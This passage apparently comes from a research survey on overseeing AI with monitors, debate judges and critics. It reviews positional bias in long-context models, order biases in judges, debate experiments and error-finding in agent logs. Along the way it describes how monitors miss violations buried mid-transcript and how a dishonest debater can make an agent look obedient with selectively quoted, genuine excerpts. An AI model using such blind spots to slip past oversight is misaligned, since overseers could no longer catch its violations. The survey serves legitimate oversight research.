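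Accuracy was lowest when the puzzle was in the middle of the input, as long as the input filled no more than half of the context window. With longer inputs, accuracy at the beginning dropped to the level of the middle or below, while accuracy at the end stayed higher. When the window was nearly full, the models generally did better the closer the puzzle was to the end. *HELMET* (2024) reports a similar pattern at up to 128,000 tokens. Models generally favoured text near the end, and often used the middle of long inputs better than the beginning.

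If this also holds for newer models, a monitor that reads a nearly full window may have the most trouble with the user's first instructions, which in the earlier database example limited the agent to test data. However, the six models had much smaller windows than today's leading models, so newer models may have a different turning point or none.

Each puzzle came with two yes-or-no questions, one about a fact stated in the text and one that required an inference. If the text says that Julie is younger than Julian and Samantha is younger than Julie, the first question asks whether Julie is younger than Julian, and the second asks whether Samantha is. Qwen-2.5-32B made the right inference 82 per cent of the time when it got the stated fact right, and 38 per cent when it didn't. Position mattered much less once a model had the fact right, so Veseli and colleagues conclude that position bias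 mostly affects finding information. But finding it isn't always enough. The models that Du and colleagues tested could recite a problem perfectly and still fail to solve it.

The U shape also appears in much newer models. Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *General Decision Models*, tested Jev, which chooses from a fixed set of options instead of writing text, alongside the ordinary language models DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3. On texts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, all three did worst when the evidence was near the middle, where Jev's accuracy fell to 80.4 per cent. A monitor that only answers "flag" or "pass" still has to find the evidence, so position could also matter when using a model like Jev, which might appeal to operators as a monitor because it answers in less than a second.

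### The same problem at the end and in the middle

The largest recent drops come from Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*. They placed a school mathematics problem in the middle or at the end of a long text, and surrounded it with other problems with worked solutions, other problems without solutions, or ordinary prose. They tested nine models at 8,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, with 50 problems in each condition.

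The next table shows accuracy for eight of the models, with each developer's older model above its newer one.

| Model | Solved problems, 64,000 tokens: end | Middle | Unsolved problems, 8,000 tokens: end | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 96% | 8% | 98% | 22% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100% | 68% | 100% | 44% |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 90% | 56% | 90% | 64% |
| GLM-5.1 | 96% | 98% | 100% | 64% |
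| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98% | 98% | 94% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 96% | 100% | 68% |
| Kimi k2.5 | 98% | 92% | 94% | 40% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 94% | 96% | 98% | 78% |

The ninth model, the small Qwen 2.5-7B, fell from 94 per cent to zero among solved problems at 64,000 tokens. Three of the four newer models declined little in that condition, but all four did badly among unsolved problems. With only 50 problems per condition, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

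Surrounding the problem with ordinary prose lowered scores much less. Of the five older models, three stayed within four points of their scores with the problem at the end, at every length. Qwen lost about 30 points at 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, and GLM-4.7-FlashX lost 14 at 64,000, though the GLM drop may be chance. For most of these models, then, putting the problem in the middle hurt scores mainly when the surrounding text competed with it.

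Among the five older models, 76 per cent of the errors on problems in the middle matched the answer to a surrounding problem, compared with 22 per cent of the errors on problems at the end. Most of the matches at the end were coincidences, because many of the answers are small whole numbers.

Some of these failures may have little to do with reading, because a model given dozens of unsolved problems also has to work out which one it is supposed to solve. Zhang and colleagues accept that their results don't fully separate this confusion from positional bias. They also never placed the target problem at the beginning, so their results show that accuracy is higher at the end than in the middle, but not whether it follows a U shape or rises steadily towards the end.

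At 8,000 tokens, repeating the problem at the end, with the original still in the middle, brought all nine models within four points of their end scores. A second copy in the middle was less reliable. It raised Kimi k2.5 from 40 to 92 per cent and MiMo-v2-Flash from 22 to 70, but left Qwen at 4 per cent. At 64,000 tokens, a copy at the end fully restored MiMo-v2-Flash's score, while Qwen reached 84 per cent instead of 94 and GLM-4.7-FlashX reached 78 instead of 90.

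### Why the ends might have an advantage

One proposed cause is causal attention, the rule that each token can draw information only from itself and earlier tokens. A model applies attention in layers, each working on the results of the one below, so early tokens have more routes to the end of the text than later ones. In a two-layer model reading four tokens, the first token has four routes to the last, because the first layer can carry its information to any of the four positions and the second layer can carry it from there to the last. The third token has two routes, and the fourth has one.

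Wu, Wang and colleagues proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) that in a model with only such attention, the first token's share of the influence would approach 100 per cent as the number of layers grew. Real models don't behave like this, since they usually handle recent text well.

Residual connections may be the missing part. In a real model, each layer adds the output of attention to a token's existing content instead of replacing that content, so the last token's content can pass straight up through every layer. This gives recent text an advantage because the model predicts the next token from the last token's final state.

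*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) combines both effects in a simplified model where each token attends equally to itself and every token before it. With four tokens, the model gives the following shares of influence on the last token's final state. The bottom row assumes that each layer keeps half of a token's previous content and takes the other half from attention.

| Model | 1st token | 2nd token | 3rd token | 4th token |
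|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, attention only | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 layers, attention only | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| 3 layers, attention only | 72% | 20% | 6% | 2% |
| 3 layers, with residual connections | 38% | 22% | 16% | 24% |

With attention alone, more layers shift the influence towards the beginning. Residual connections restore the end and produce a lopsided U. For long texts and *H* layers of attention alone, the influence of a token at a fraction *x* of the way through is proportional to

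(ln 1/*x*)^(*H* − 1) / (*H* − 1)!

With three layers, this is 10.6 for a token 1 per cent of the way in and 0.24 for one halfway through, a 44-fold difference.

Chowdhury measured the influence of each position in a 24-layer Qwen2 model with random weights and found the predicted U shape before any training. The shape was the same without positional encoding, the signal that tells a model the order of words, which other researchers had blamed for the bias. The U remained after training, and the ratio between the most and least influential positions rose from about 100 to about 1,000. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, also attribute the shape to causal attention and residual connections, but in their theory positional encoding contributes too.

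An older experiment supports part of this account. Liu and colleagues tested Flan-UL2, which can read its input in both directions. On inputs no longer than those it was trained on, its accuracy varied by only 1.9 percentage points with the position of the evidence. On longer inputs, it too did worse when the evidence was in the middle.

The design of the model can't be the whole explanation. Chowdhury's formula depends on how far through the text a token is, but not on the size of the context window, so it doesn't predict that the beginning will lose its advantage once the window is half full. Veseli and colleagues suggest that the bias towards the beginning comes partly from training mostly on short texts. In experiments by Wu and colleagues with small attention-only models, a U-shaped pattern appeared only when the answers in the training data were always in the first or last place.

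Training may also reduce the bias. In *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026), the model Hunyuan-A13B was initially worst at predicting answers when the evidence was 30 to 80 per cent of the way through texts of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens. Further training on long texts substantially reduced this weakness. Chowdhury doesn't consider the bias insurmountable either, and notes that a passage's influence on a model is not the same as the model's accuracy. A model may need only a little influence from the right passage to answer correctly.

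When nothing in view is relevant, many models give much of their attention to the first token, which is called an attention sink. Some recent designs prevent this, but they may not also reduce positional bias. Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026) compared four designs in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* and found that attention sinks and positional bias changed independently. Their models had only about a million parameters, however, and one of the designs did not show an effect that it has in large models.

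### Judges that favour a side

Order can bias a judge even when the whole input is short. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), models judged two answers, then judged them again in the opposite order. All showed a strong bias, and most favoured the answer that came first. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) describes debate judges that chose answer A over answer B even after the arguments had swapped places.

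Speaking last can also help a side win. In *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024), GPT-3.5 favoured the side that finished the debate, and it also preferred whichever answer the prompt listed second. In *Debatrix* (2024), GPT-4 judged debates between four teams and always chose one of the two that spoke later, usually the last one. This may be because the last speaker can rebut everyone else and nobody can reply. If so, the debate's rules are part of the problem, and a judge that reads the transcript better might still be misled.

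These judges are all old, and the direction of the bias varied between them, so an operator would have to measure it again for any new judge. Prompting can reduce some order effects. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025), models ranked the arguments in a debate, and their performance depended on where an argument appeared. Worked examples with step-by-step reasoning reduced this effect.

How a side presents its case can also sway human judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each judge one written debate about a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as jargon, extra length or anchoring (exploiting people's tendency to stick to the first information they receive). Across all the tricks, judgements shifted by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. The estimate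 for anchoring alone was 9.2 points, but not statistically significant. The researchers kept only debates in which the trick had changed the verdict of at least one language model, so tricks that haven't been screened this way may work less well.

### Swapping, reordering and repeating

The usual remedy for a judge's order bias is to ask twice, swapping the order of the answers, and average the results. Suppose the judge would give answer A a 60 per cent chance of being right if order had no effect, and whichever answer comes first gains 15 percentage points. A then gets 75 per cent when it comes first and 45 per cent when it comes second, which average to the unbiased 60. If the judge only names a winner, it picks A once and B once, and the operator can call a tie.

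Speeches in a debate are harder to swap because a rebuttal has to follow the argument it rebuts. The operator can exchange the labels A and B, but changing who speaks last requires a new debate.

Swapping the order of the two sides also doesn't move evidence in the material they both discuss. If a judge reads a transcript and then two opposing verdicts on it, a command in the middle of the transcript stays in the same place whichever verdict comes first. A judge that overlooks the command both times may well give the same wrong answer twice, and the operator could mistake this consistency for accuracy.

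To reduce missed evidence, the operator would have to rearrange the material itself. Reversing 20 passages isn't enough, because the tenth only moves to eleventh place. Putting the second half before the first would move the tenth passage to the end, where GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 63.2 per cent, compared with 53.8 per cent in tenth place. But the passages from both ends would then be in the middle, so the model would need to read the material in both orders.

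A monitor that combines two such readings should flag the transcript if either reading finds a violation. Averaging their scores works poorly, because a reading that misses the violation pulls the average down. If each reading wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless transcripts and the errors are independent, flagging on either reading gives a false positive rate of just under 4 per cent.

Rearranging a transcript can also change its meaning. In the database example, moving the second half of the session to the front would put the deletion before the settings change that made it harmful. Incremental monitoring avoids this problem because it keeps the original order.

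Other methods move only the important passages. Yi, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Basin*, use a few examples to measure which input positions a model attends to most, then put the most relevant documents there. This improved results on 10 models without further training. It works when a search can rank documents by their relevance to a question, but a monitor seldom knows in advance which actions are relevant.

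Repetition has the same limitation. An operator can easily repeat the monitor's instructions after the transcript, but can repeat the violation only after someone has found it. In a debate, the debaters are responsible for finding it. When one of them quotes a passage from the middle of a long record, the quotation works much like the extra copy of the mathematics problem, because the judge reads the passage again shortly before the verdict.

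## Can a debate judge decide from excerpts?

A judge who decides from quotations depends on the debaters to choose the right ones. Most tests of how well this works use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about texts of around 5,000 words. In the standard experiment, only the debaters can read the text, usually a science fiction story, and the judge uses their arguments and quotations to choose between two answers.

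The hidden story stands in for any source that an overseer cannot read in full, such as a 500,000-token transcript that exceeds a debate judge's context window or is too long for the judge to read reliably. Because the stories are fiction, judges can rarely guess the answer from general knowledge. Researchers also pick hard questions, which most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but careful readers got right with unlimited time.

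### Arguments for readers in a hurry

The first experiments let judges see the story but gave them little time. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers in up to 500 characters, with one to three short excerpts as evidence. Online workers then had 90 seconds to choose between two answers, given the story alone, the story and the excerpts, or the story, excerpts and arguments.

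For about half of the questions, both hurried and careful readers had found the wrong answer tempting. On these, the excerpts raised workers' accuracy from 68.0 per cent with the story alone to 73.3 per cent, but adding the arguments did not raise it further (71.7 per cent).

The writers had not responded to each other, so a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a rebuttal to each argument. Judges now had up to five minutes. They were right 74.8 per cent of the time with only the story and excerpts, 72.8 per cent when arguments were added and 72.2 per cent when rebuttals were added as well. None of the differences was statistically significant. But judges in both studies could search the story themselves, so the results are weak evidence about judges who see the source only through excerpts.

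### Hiding the story

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, withheld the story from the judges and recruited stronger debaters, mostly from New York University's debate team. Each turn could have up to 750 characters, including at most 250 of quotations, which the software marked as genuine. After every round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and could either stop or ask for another round.

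A judge who gave the right answer a probability of *p* and extended the debate *t* times scored

log₂ *p* − 0.05 × *t*

points. Giving both answers 50 per cent at the start scores −1. A judge who is 80 per cent sure after two extensions scores −0.42 if right and −2.42 if wrong. The rule therefore rewards honest confidence and puts a small price on further reading.

The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84 per cent of debates and 74 per cent of consultancies. On average, debaters revealed only 3.5 per cent of the story, or about 220 of its 6,300 tokens. Consultants revealed 5.8 per cent, but a dishonest consultant could leave out whatever contradicted their answer, and nobody else could supply it. Having an opponent choose some of the excerpts helped judges more than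 seeing extra text.

GPT-4 was a poor substitute for the student debaters. Judges were right in 78 per cent of its debates and 80 per cent of its consultancies. It quoted less than the students did, and 35 per cent of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3 per cent for the students.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues got better results from models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each speech, and a model without access to the story picked the most persuasive one. The whole debate had a 900-word limit. The next table compares the two studies.

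| Study | Debaters | Judges | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Models | 54% | 76% |

In Khan and colleagues' study, human judges with no help scored 60 per cent and model judges scored 48 per cent. A model that read the whole story scored 92.5 per cent. Debate closed about 60 per cent of the gap between judging with no help and reading the whole story.

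The judges' accuracy seems to have come mostly from the quotations. Model judges were most accurate when they saw only verified quotations, less accurate when they also saw arguments, and least accurate with arguments alone. Free argument helped the debater defending the wrong answer. These results fit the experiment with hurried readers, who benefited from excerpts but not from arguments.

Debaters also failed most often at choosing quotations. Michael and colleagues found that the honest debater had not used important evidence in 46 per cent of the debates that the judge got wrong. Khan and colleagues blamed poor choice of quotations by the honest side in 67 per cent of such debates. Often the story, which was about 7,000 tokens long, contained a passage that would have settled the question, but the debaters had missed or ignored it.

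Pooling several human judges' verdicts could make up for some of these failures. When Khan and colleagues combined up to six people's verdicts on a question, weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 88 per cent to between 95 and 98 per cent. But six people reading 900 words each read about as many words in total as the story contains, so pooling saves no reading at this length. It would save a great deal if the source were 100 times longer and the debates stayed the same length.

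### When the judge can read everything

Kenton and colleagues tested whether the QuALITY results hold for other material. In three of their nine tasks, the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. The texts were QuALITY stories, Wikipedia articles and experts' explanations of difficult science questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and four models of varying ability judged. Three judges did better with a debate than with neither a debate nor the text, but the weakest, Gemma 7B, did not.

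All four judges, including Gemma 7B, did best when they read the text. A judge that can read a source reliably should therefore do so. In Khan and colleagues' results, a model that read the story beat model judges of debates by about 17 percentage points. Long inputs would have to lower the reader's accuracy by roughly that much before debate caught up, assuming the debaters don't also get worse as the source grows.

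Kenton and colleagues also studied debates and single-adviser consultancies in which a model argued for the answer it thought was right. On the tasks with hidden text, the model had chosen correctly 88 per cent of the time, so mostly agreeing with the adviser was a good strategy, and judges were more accurate overall in consultancies than in debates. When the model was wrong, though, judges noticed much more often in a debate. This result matters more for oversight, because an overseer doesn't help if it agrees with the model whenever the model is wrong.

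In tasks without hidden text, such as mathematics and logic, debate had little or no advantage over letting a weaker judge answer alone. In 11 of 12 wrong verdicts on logic puzzles, the strongest judge had made a reasoning error of its own. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the other side's case.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports better results with newer models. It tests whether debate can produce reliable reward labels, meaning verdicts that developers could use to train a stronger model. A proposer solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defends the solution. A critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker judge, which sees both the problem and the solution, decides whether the solution is correct. The comparison condition has no critic.

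The judge's score is macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. The table shows how much debate changed this score. The last two columns show the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had checked the solution itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change with debate | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
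|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The gain for the larger Qwen pair halved to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt. The changes for the last two pairs were not statistically significant. In those two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. The judges also checked less once a critic had given its opinion, and tended to summarise that opinion instead of testing it. In the three successful pairs, debate mainly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions. With only five pairs, this explanation is still a hypothesis.

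A judge that sees only excerpts has to rely on the other debater to point out when the omitted text contradicts them. This is a weakness compared with judging a program, where the judge can test the critic's claim on an example.

### More rounds and longer speeches

Letting the debaters say and quote more made little difference in most experiments. Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds and found that model judges were most accurate after one or two. GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate after the second round, while GPT-4-Turbo stayed about the same. Kenton and colleagues cut debates from three rounds to one and found no significant effect.

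*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also found that judges did equally well with one turn and two when the debaters were trained. When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals from their debates, the judge in the three successful pairs reached the same verdict 94 to 99 per cent of the time. If one opening critique is enough, the judge has less to read and each verdict costs less.

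Extra rounds may not help because they add little new evidence. Khan and colleagues often saw honest debaters repeat earlier quotations instead of finding better ones. Some questions may also need only one good excerpt. Rounds could matter more in cases like the earlier database example, which needs three excerpts and where the debaters might have to argue about whether the user approved the change of settings. There is weak evidence for this in the human debates, where a quarter of the wrong verdicts came from judges who had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other.

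Longer speeches can mislead a judge. When Khan and colleagues asked debaters for 100, 200 or 300 words, GPT-4-Turbo as judge favoured the longer speeches, even over shorter and more truthful ones. Human judges have a milder form of this bias. In the 90-second experiment, every ten extra words in an argument made workers about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose its answer. But length did not obviously harm human judges' accuracy. In several trial versions of Khan and colleagues' experiment, some with speeches of about 100 words and some with more than 300, they were right in 86 to 92 per cent of debates. Giving both sides the same limit is safest.

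Context windows can limit the length of a debate. In *Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025), two small models that could see an image argued about it before a judge that could not. Their context windows limited them to two rounds. On questions where the debaters disagreed, the judge was right about 59 to 60 per cent of the time. The best debater alone was right 55 per cent of the time. The judge had only the debaters' own descriptions of the image and no verified quotations, so both descriptions could leave out the same detail.

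### Debates that overflow the window

All these debates were short enough for the judge to read at once. *Debatrix* deals with longer ones, transcribed from university competitions. The 22 debates had eight speeches each and averaged about 15,100 tokens. GPT-3.5-Turbo had a context window of 16,385 tokens, which also had to hold its instructions and answer. Given whole debates, it finished only 13.6 per cent of them and never picked a winning team.

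Debatrix has the model read one speech at a time and write notes on it. For each new speech, the model sees that speech and its notes on the earlier ones, and it makes the final decision from the notes alone. The notes are about a sixth as long as the speeches. By the eighth speech, the model therefore reads about 1,900 tokens of speech and 2,200 tokens of notes, well within its window. If *x* is the length of a speech, reading all eight takes

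8*x* + (1 + 2 + … + 8) × *x*/6 = 14*x*

tokens at most, or 1.75 times the length of the debate. The full system does this separately for four aspects of the debate, such as the arguments and the use of sources, and then combines the results.

With this method the model finished judging every debate and picked a winning team 51.5 per cent of the time. GPT-4, which could read the debates whole, did so 34.8 per cent of the time, partly because it favoured late speakers. But Debatrix looks less accurate when compared with simple baselines. Four teams took part in each debate and most debates had two winners, so random guessing would have been right about 43 per cent of the time. Always picking the team that opened for the opposition would have been right 73 per cent of the time.

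Notes made the debate fit into the window, but there is little sign that they improved the judging. When the model reread the earlier speeches in full instead of its notes, it finished two thirds of the debates and was right in about 55 per cent of those. That is slightly more than with notes, although the debates it finished may have been the shorter ones. With notes but without the division into four aspects, it was right only 30.3 per cent of the time.

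### From one story to a million tokens

A million-token window could hold about 160 QuALITY stories. Current models can read one story easily, so nobody needs a debate to answer questions about it. The experiments show that people and models can often reach the right answer from a few well-chosen excerpts, but not that debaters can find those excerpts in a source too long for the judge.

Michael and colleagues find it promising that judges needed so little of the story. The number of excerpts a judge needs depends more on the question than on the length of the source. If the story were part of a million-token text, the same 220 tokens might still settle the question.

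The honest debater would have about 160 times as much text to search. Suppose a judge is right 90 per cent of the time when the honest debater quotes the decisive passage, and 40 per cent of the time when it doesn't. If the debater finds and quotes the passage in 95 per cent of cases, the judge is right 87.5 per cent of the time. If it does so in only half, the judge's accuracy falls to 65 per cent, even though the judge reads no more text.

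The judge might not notice anything wrong. In the database example, a dishonest debater could quote the user's permission to delete test data and then the command that deletes "test". Both quotations would be genuine, and together they would make the agent look obedient. Only the edit at action 400 shows otherwise, and the judge would not see it if the honest debater overlooked it.

Newer models probably choose quotations better than GPT-4-Turbo did, but Khan and colleagues left open whether their results would hold with a much larger body of evidence. None of the experiments above varied the length of the source while keeping the question the same. A direct test would hide each story among 10, 50 or 150 others, give the debaters the whole collection and keep the judge's limit at 900 words. A second judge would read the whole collection itself, and comparing the two judges would show at what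 length, if any, debate becomes the better method. The added stories would need to share characters and settings with the original, or the debaters could find the right one by searching for a name.

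## Do critics find errors in long work?

A debate judge can rely on an opponent to bring up the decisive passage, but a critic has to find it alone. Suppose a model writes a 100-page report on a new drug. On page 10 it writes that the trial excluded patients with kidney disease, but on page 90 it recommends the drug for these patients because the trial found it safe. To answer a needle-test question about which patients the trial excluded, a model would only have to find one sentence. A critic gets only the report and an instruction to look for faults. It has to notice the problem with the recommendation, point it out, and connect it with a statement 80 pages earlier.

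As a report gets longer, the difficulty of finding contradictions grows faster than that of finding a named fact. In a report with 200 claims, a search for a named fact has to cover 200 claims, but any of 19,900 pairs of claims could contradict each other. With 2,000 claims, the search is ten times as long and there are almost 2 million pairs. Most pairs are unrelated, so a critic needn't compare them all, but it does have to recognise the few that matter.

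### Summaries and short programs

Early work on critics used short texts. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models at OpenAI to criticise summaries. One critique was that a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom when the setting was a video game. People who saw such critiques found about 50 per cent more flaws than people who did not. Most of the source texts had fewer than 2,048 tokens, a length that takes about six minutes to read.

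The same models also gave yes-or-no verdicts on whether a summary had a flaw. Their critiques lagged behind these verdicts at identifying flaws, and the gap did not clearly narrow as the models grew larger. Saunders and colleagues concluded that models may detect flaws that they don't describe.

OpenAI later built CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written. The contractors described each bug, so the researchers knew what a good critique had to mention. The contractors were also asked to check that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught more of these bugs than experienced contractors, who typically spent 50 minutes on a program.

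CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints more often than people did. Critiques that made more claims caught more real bugs but contained more false claims. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trade-off between missed violations and false alarms across 22 models used as monitors. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and made fewer false claims.

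McAleese and colleagues warned that their programs were usually short, never spanned several files, and had no bugs spread over many lines. OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* added that supervising future agents would require new methods to help people understand long and complex tasks.

### Errors in long reasoning

*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeltaBench, which tests how well critics find errors in the reasoning that models write before they answer. It has 1,236 pieces of reasoning, which average 4,418 tokens and 16 sections each. Human experts marked the sections that contained errors, and the critics had to name every marked section.

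GPT-4 Turbo did best, with an average F1 score of 40.8 per cent. Its recall was 57.2 per cent but its precision was only 37.4 per cent, so most of the sections it flagged were sound. Models trained to reason had no advantage. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 27.0 per cent, while the small GPT-4o mini scored 37.8 per cent. Models were also worse at criticising their own reasoning than that of other models, and DeepSeek-R1's score was 36 per cent lower on its own work. Using copies of one model as both worker and critic may therefore catch fewer errors than using different models.

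Critics did well on reasoning of 1,000 to 3,000 tokens and markedly worse at 4,000 to 7,000 tokens, a small fraction of GPT-4 Turbo's 128,000-token window. Some of this drop may come from how F1 is calculated. Suppose a critic catches 60 per cent of faulty sections and wrongly flags 10 per cent of sound ones. If each piece of reasoning has five sections, one of them faulty, its F1 score over many pieces is 60 per cent. If each has 20 sections, one of them faulty, the score falls to 34 per cent because there are more sound sections to flag by mistake, even though the critic judges each section as well as before.

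This effect probably doesn't explain the whole drop. It should also have lowered the scores of process reward models, which rate sections one after another, but their scores stayed fairly steady as the reasoning got longer. However, the best of these models had an F1 score of only 29.2 per cent, so judging one section at a time made the results more consistent but not better overall.

Longer reasoning may also come from harder problems, with errors that are harder to spot. *WitnessGym* (2026) reduced this problem by using one kind of bug, a reversed condition, in 400 test cases. Agents had to write a test that exposed the bug. Even when they received the relevant execution context, which narrows down where to look, they succeeded less often with longer contexts. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running on GPT-5.4, succeeded in 80 per cent of cases with short contexts and 52 per cent with long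 ones. The long cases also had more intermediate steps to work out, so the results don't separate the effect of length from that of harder reasoning.

### Faults in agents' traces

Agents' logs are far longer than the reasoning in DeltaBench. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) contains 148 logs of agents answering research questions or fixing software, in which experts marked 841 errors. The research logs averaged about 287,000 tokens and the software logs about 617,000. Models had to locate and classify each error. The next table shows how often they got the location right, and how often they got both the location and the type of error right.

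| Model | Research: place | Research: both | Software: place | Software: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.6% | 18.3% | 23.8% | 5.0% |
| o3 | 53.5% | 9.2% | too long | too long |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.2% | 10.0% | 6.0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20.4% | 4.7% | too long | too long |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.7% | 2.8% | 0% | 0% |

Models generally located errors less accurately in longer logs. The correlation between log length and accuracy was moderate (−0.38) and could partly reflect harder tasks in the longer logs.

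The models had particular trouble with errors in which an agent loses track of its context. In one log, the agent had instructions not to print more than 500 characters, but it later printed an entire file listing. The printing command looks harmless unless the critic remembers the limit. Nearly every model had an F1 score of zero on these errors, and the best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached only 18 per cent. All the models did better at spotting made-up statements, with scores of 14 to 59 per cent.

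These models date from early 2025, but the newer models in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* also had trouble finding the exact step where a run went wrong.

### Three ways to read a log

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways for a critic to read a log, using 184 logs of failed tasks, each involving a team of agents. The critic, GPT-4o, had to name the agent responsible and the decisive error, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. Even experts found this hard. Three of them spent 84 hours labelling the logs and were initially unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels.

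- All at once, the model reads the whole log and then names the agent and the step.
- Step by step, it judges each step as it comes and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- In a binary search, it decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then divides that half again until one step is left.

The next table shows the results when GPT-4o did not have the right answer to the agents' task, which an overseer usually wouldn't have either. People designed one of the agent teams by hand, and software generated the others.

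| Method | Hand-built: right agent | Hand-built: exact step | Generated: exact step | Tokens per hand-built log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | 19.1% | – |
| All at once | 53.4% | 3.5% | 13.5% | 17,106 |
| Step by step | 32.8% | 8.8% | 15.3% | 87,720 |
| Binary search | 36.2% | 6.9% | 16.6% | 34,659 |

Reading the whole log at once was the best method for identifying the agent at fault, probably because this depends on how all the agents behaved. It was the worst for identifying the exact step, but on the hand-built logs it came within five steps of the error 43.1 per cent of the time, compared with 33.6 per cent for reading step by step. Reading the whole log at once is also the cheapest method, so an operator who wants to know roughly where to look may prefer it.

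Reading step by step lets the model focus on one action at a time, but it has to judge each action before seeing the consequences. A false alarm also ends the search. If the model wrongly flagged 5 per cent of sound steps, it would reach an error at step 10 about 63 per cent of the time, but an error at step 100 only 0.6 per cent of the time. This may be why the method's accuracy fell especially steeply as logs got longer. On logs of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never found the exact step.

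A binary search reads only about twice the length of the log, since each reading is half as long as the one before, but it can't recover from a wrong choice. Searching a log of 128 steps takes seven choices, and if each is right 80 per cent of the time, the search finds the error in only 21 per cent of cases. In the earlier payments example, the challenger could count each half and compare the result with the claimed number. Here the model has no such number, so it has to judge from the content which half contains the error.

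The percentages make the differences between methods look more certain than they are, because there were only 58 hand-built logs. Reading step by step found the exact error in about five of them, and reading all at once found it in two. On the generated logs, which had at most ten steps, every method did worse than random guessing. Providing the right answer to the task raised accuracy on these logs to 25.5 per cent for the step-by-step method and 24.0 per cent for binary search.

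Random guessing may also be too easy a comparison. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) points out that if errors usually occur in the last step, a rule that always picks the last step will score well without reading anything. It proposes crediting a method only for beating the best such rule.

Zhang and colleagues got better results by combining two ways of reading. GPT-4o read the whole log to pick the agent at fault, then went through that agent's steps one by one. This found the exact step where the error occurred in 12.3 per cent of the hand-built logs, but it used 149,177 tokens per log, nearly nine times as many as a single reading.

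Models may also detect errors that they don't report, as Saunders and colleagues suspected in 2022. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its answers. On one set of logs, a probe on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model identified the failing step in 47.6 per cent of cases, compared with 14.3 per cent for the best prompt. Probes learn from labelled examples, so some of this advantage may come from learning where errors tend to occur. They also require access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a model from a provider usually don't have.

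### Critics that judge other critics

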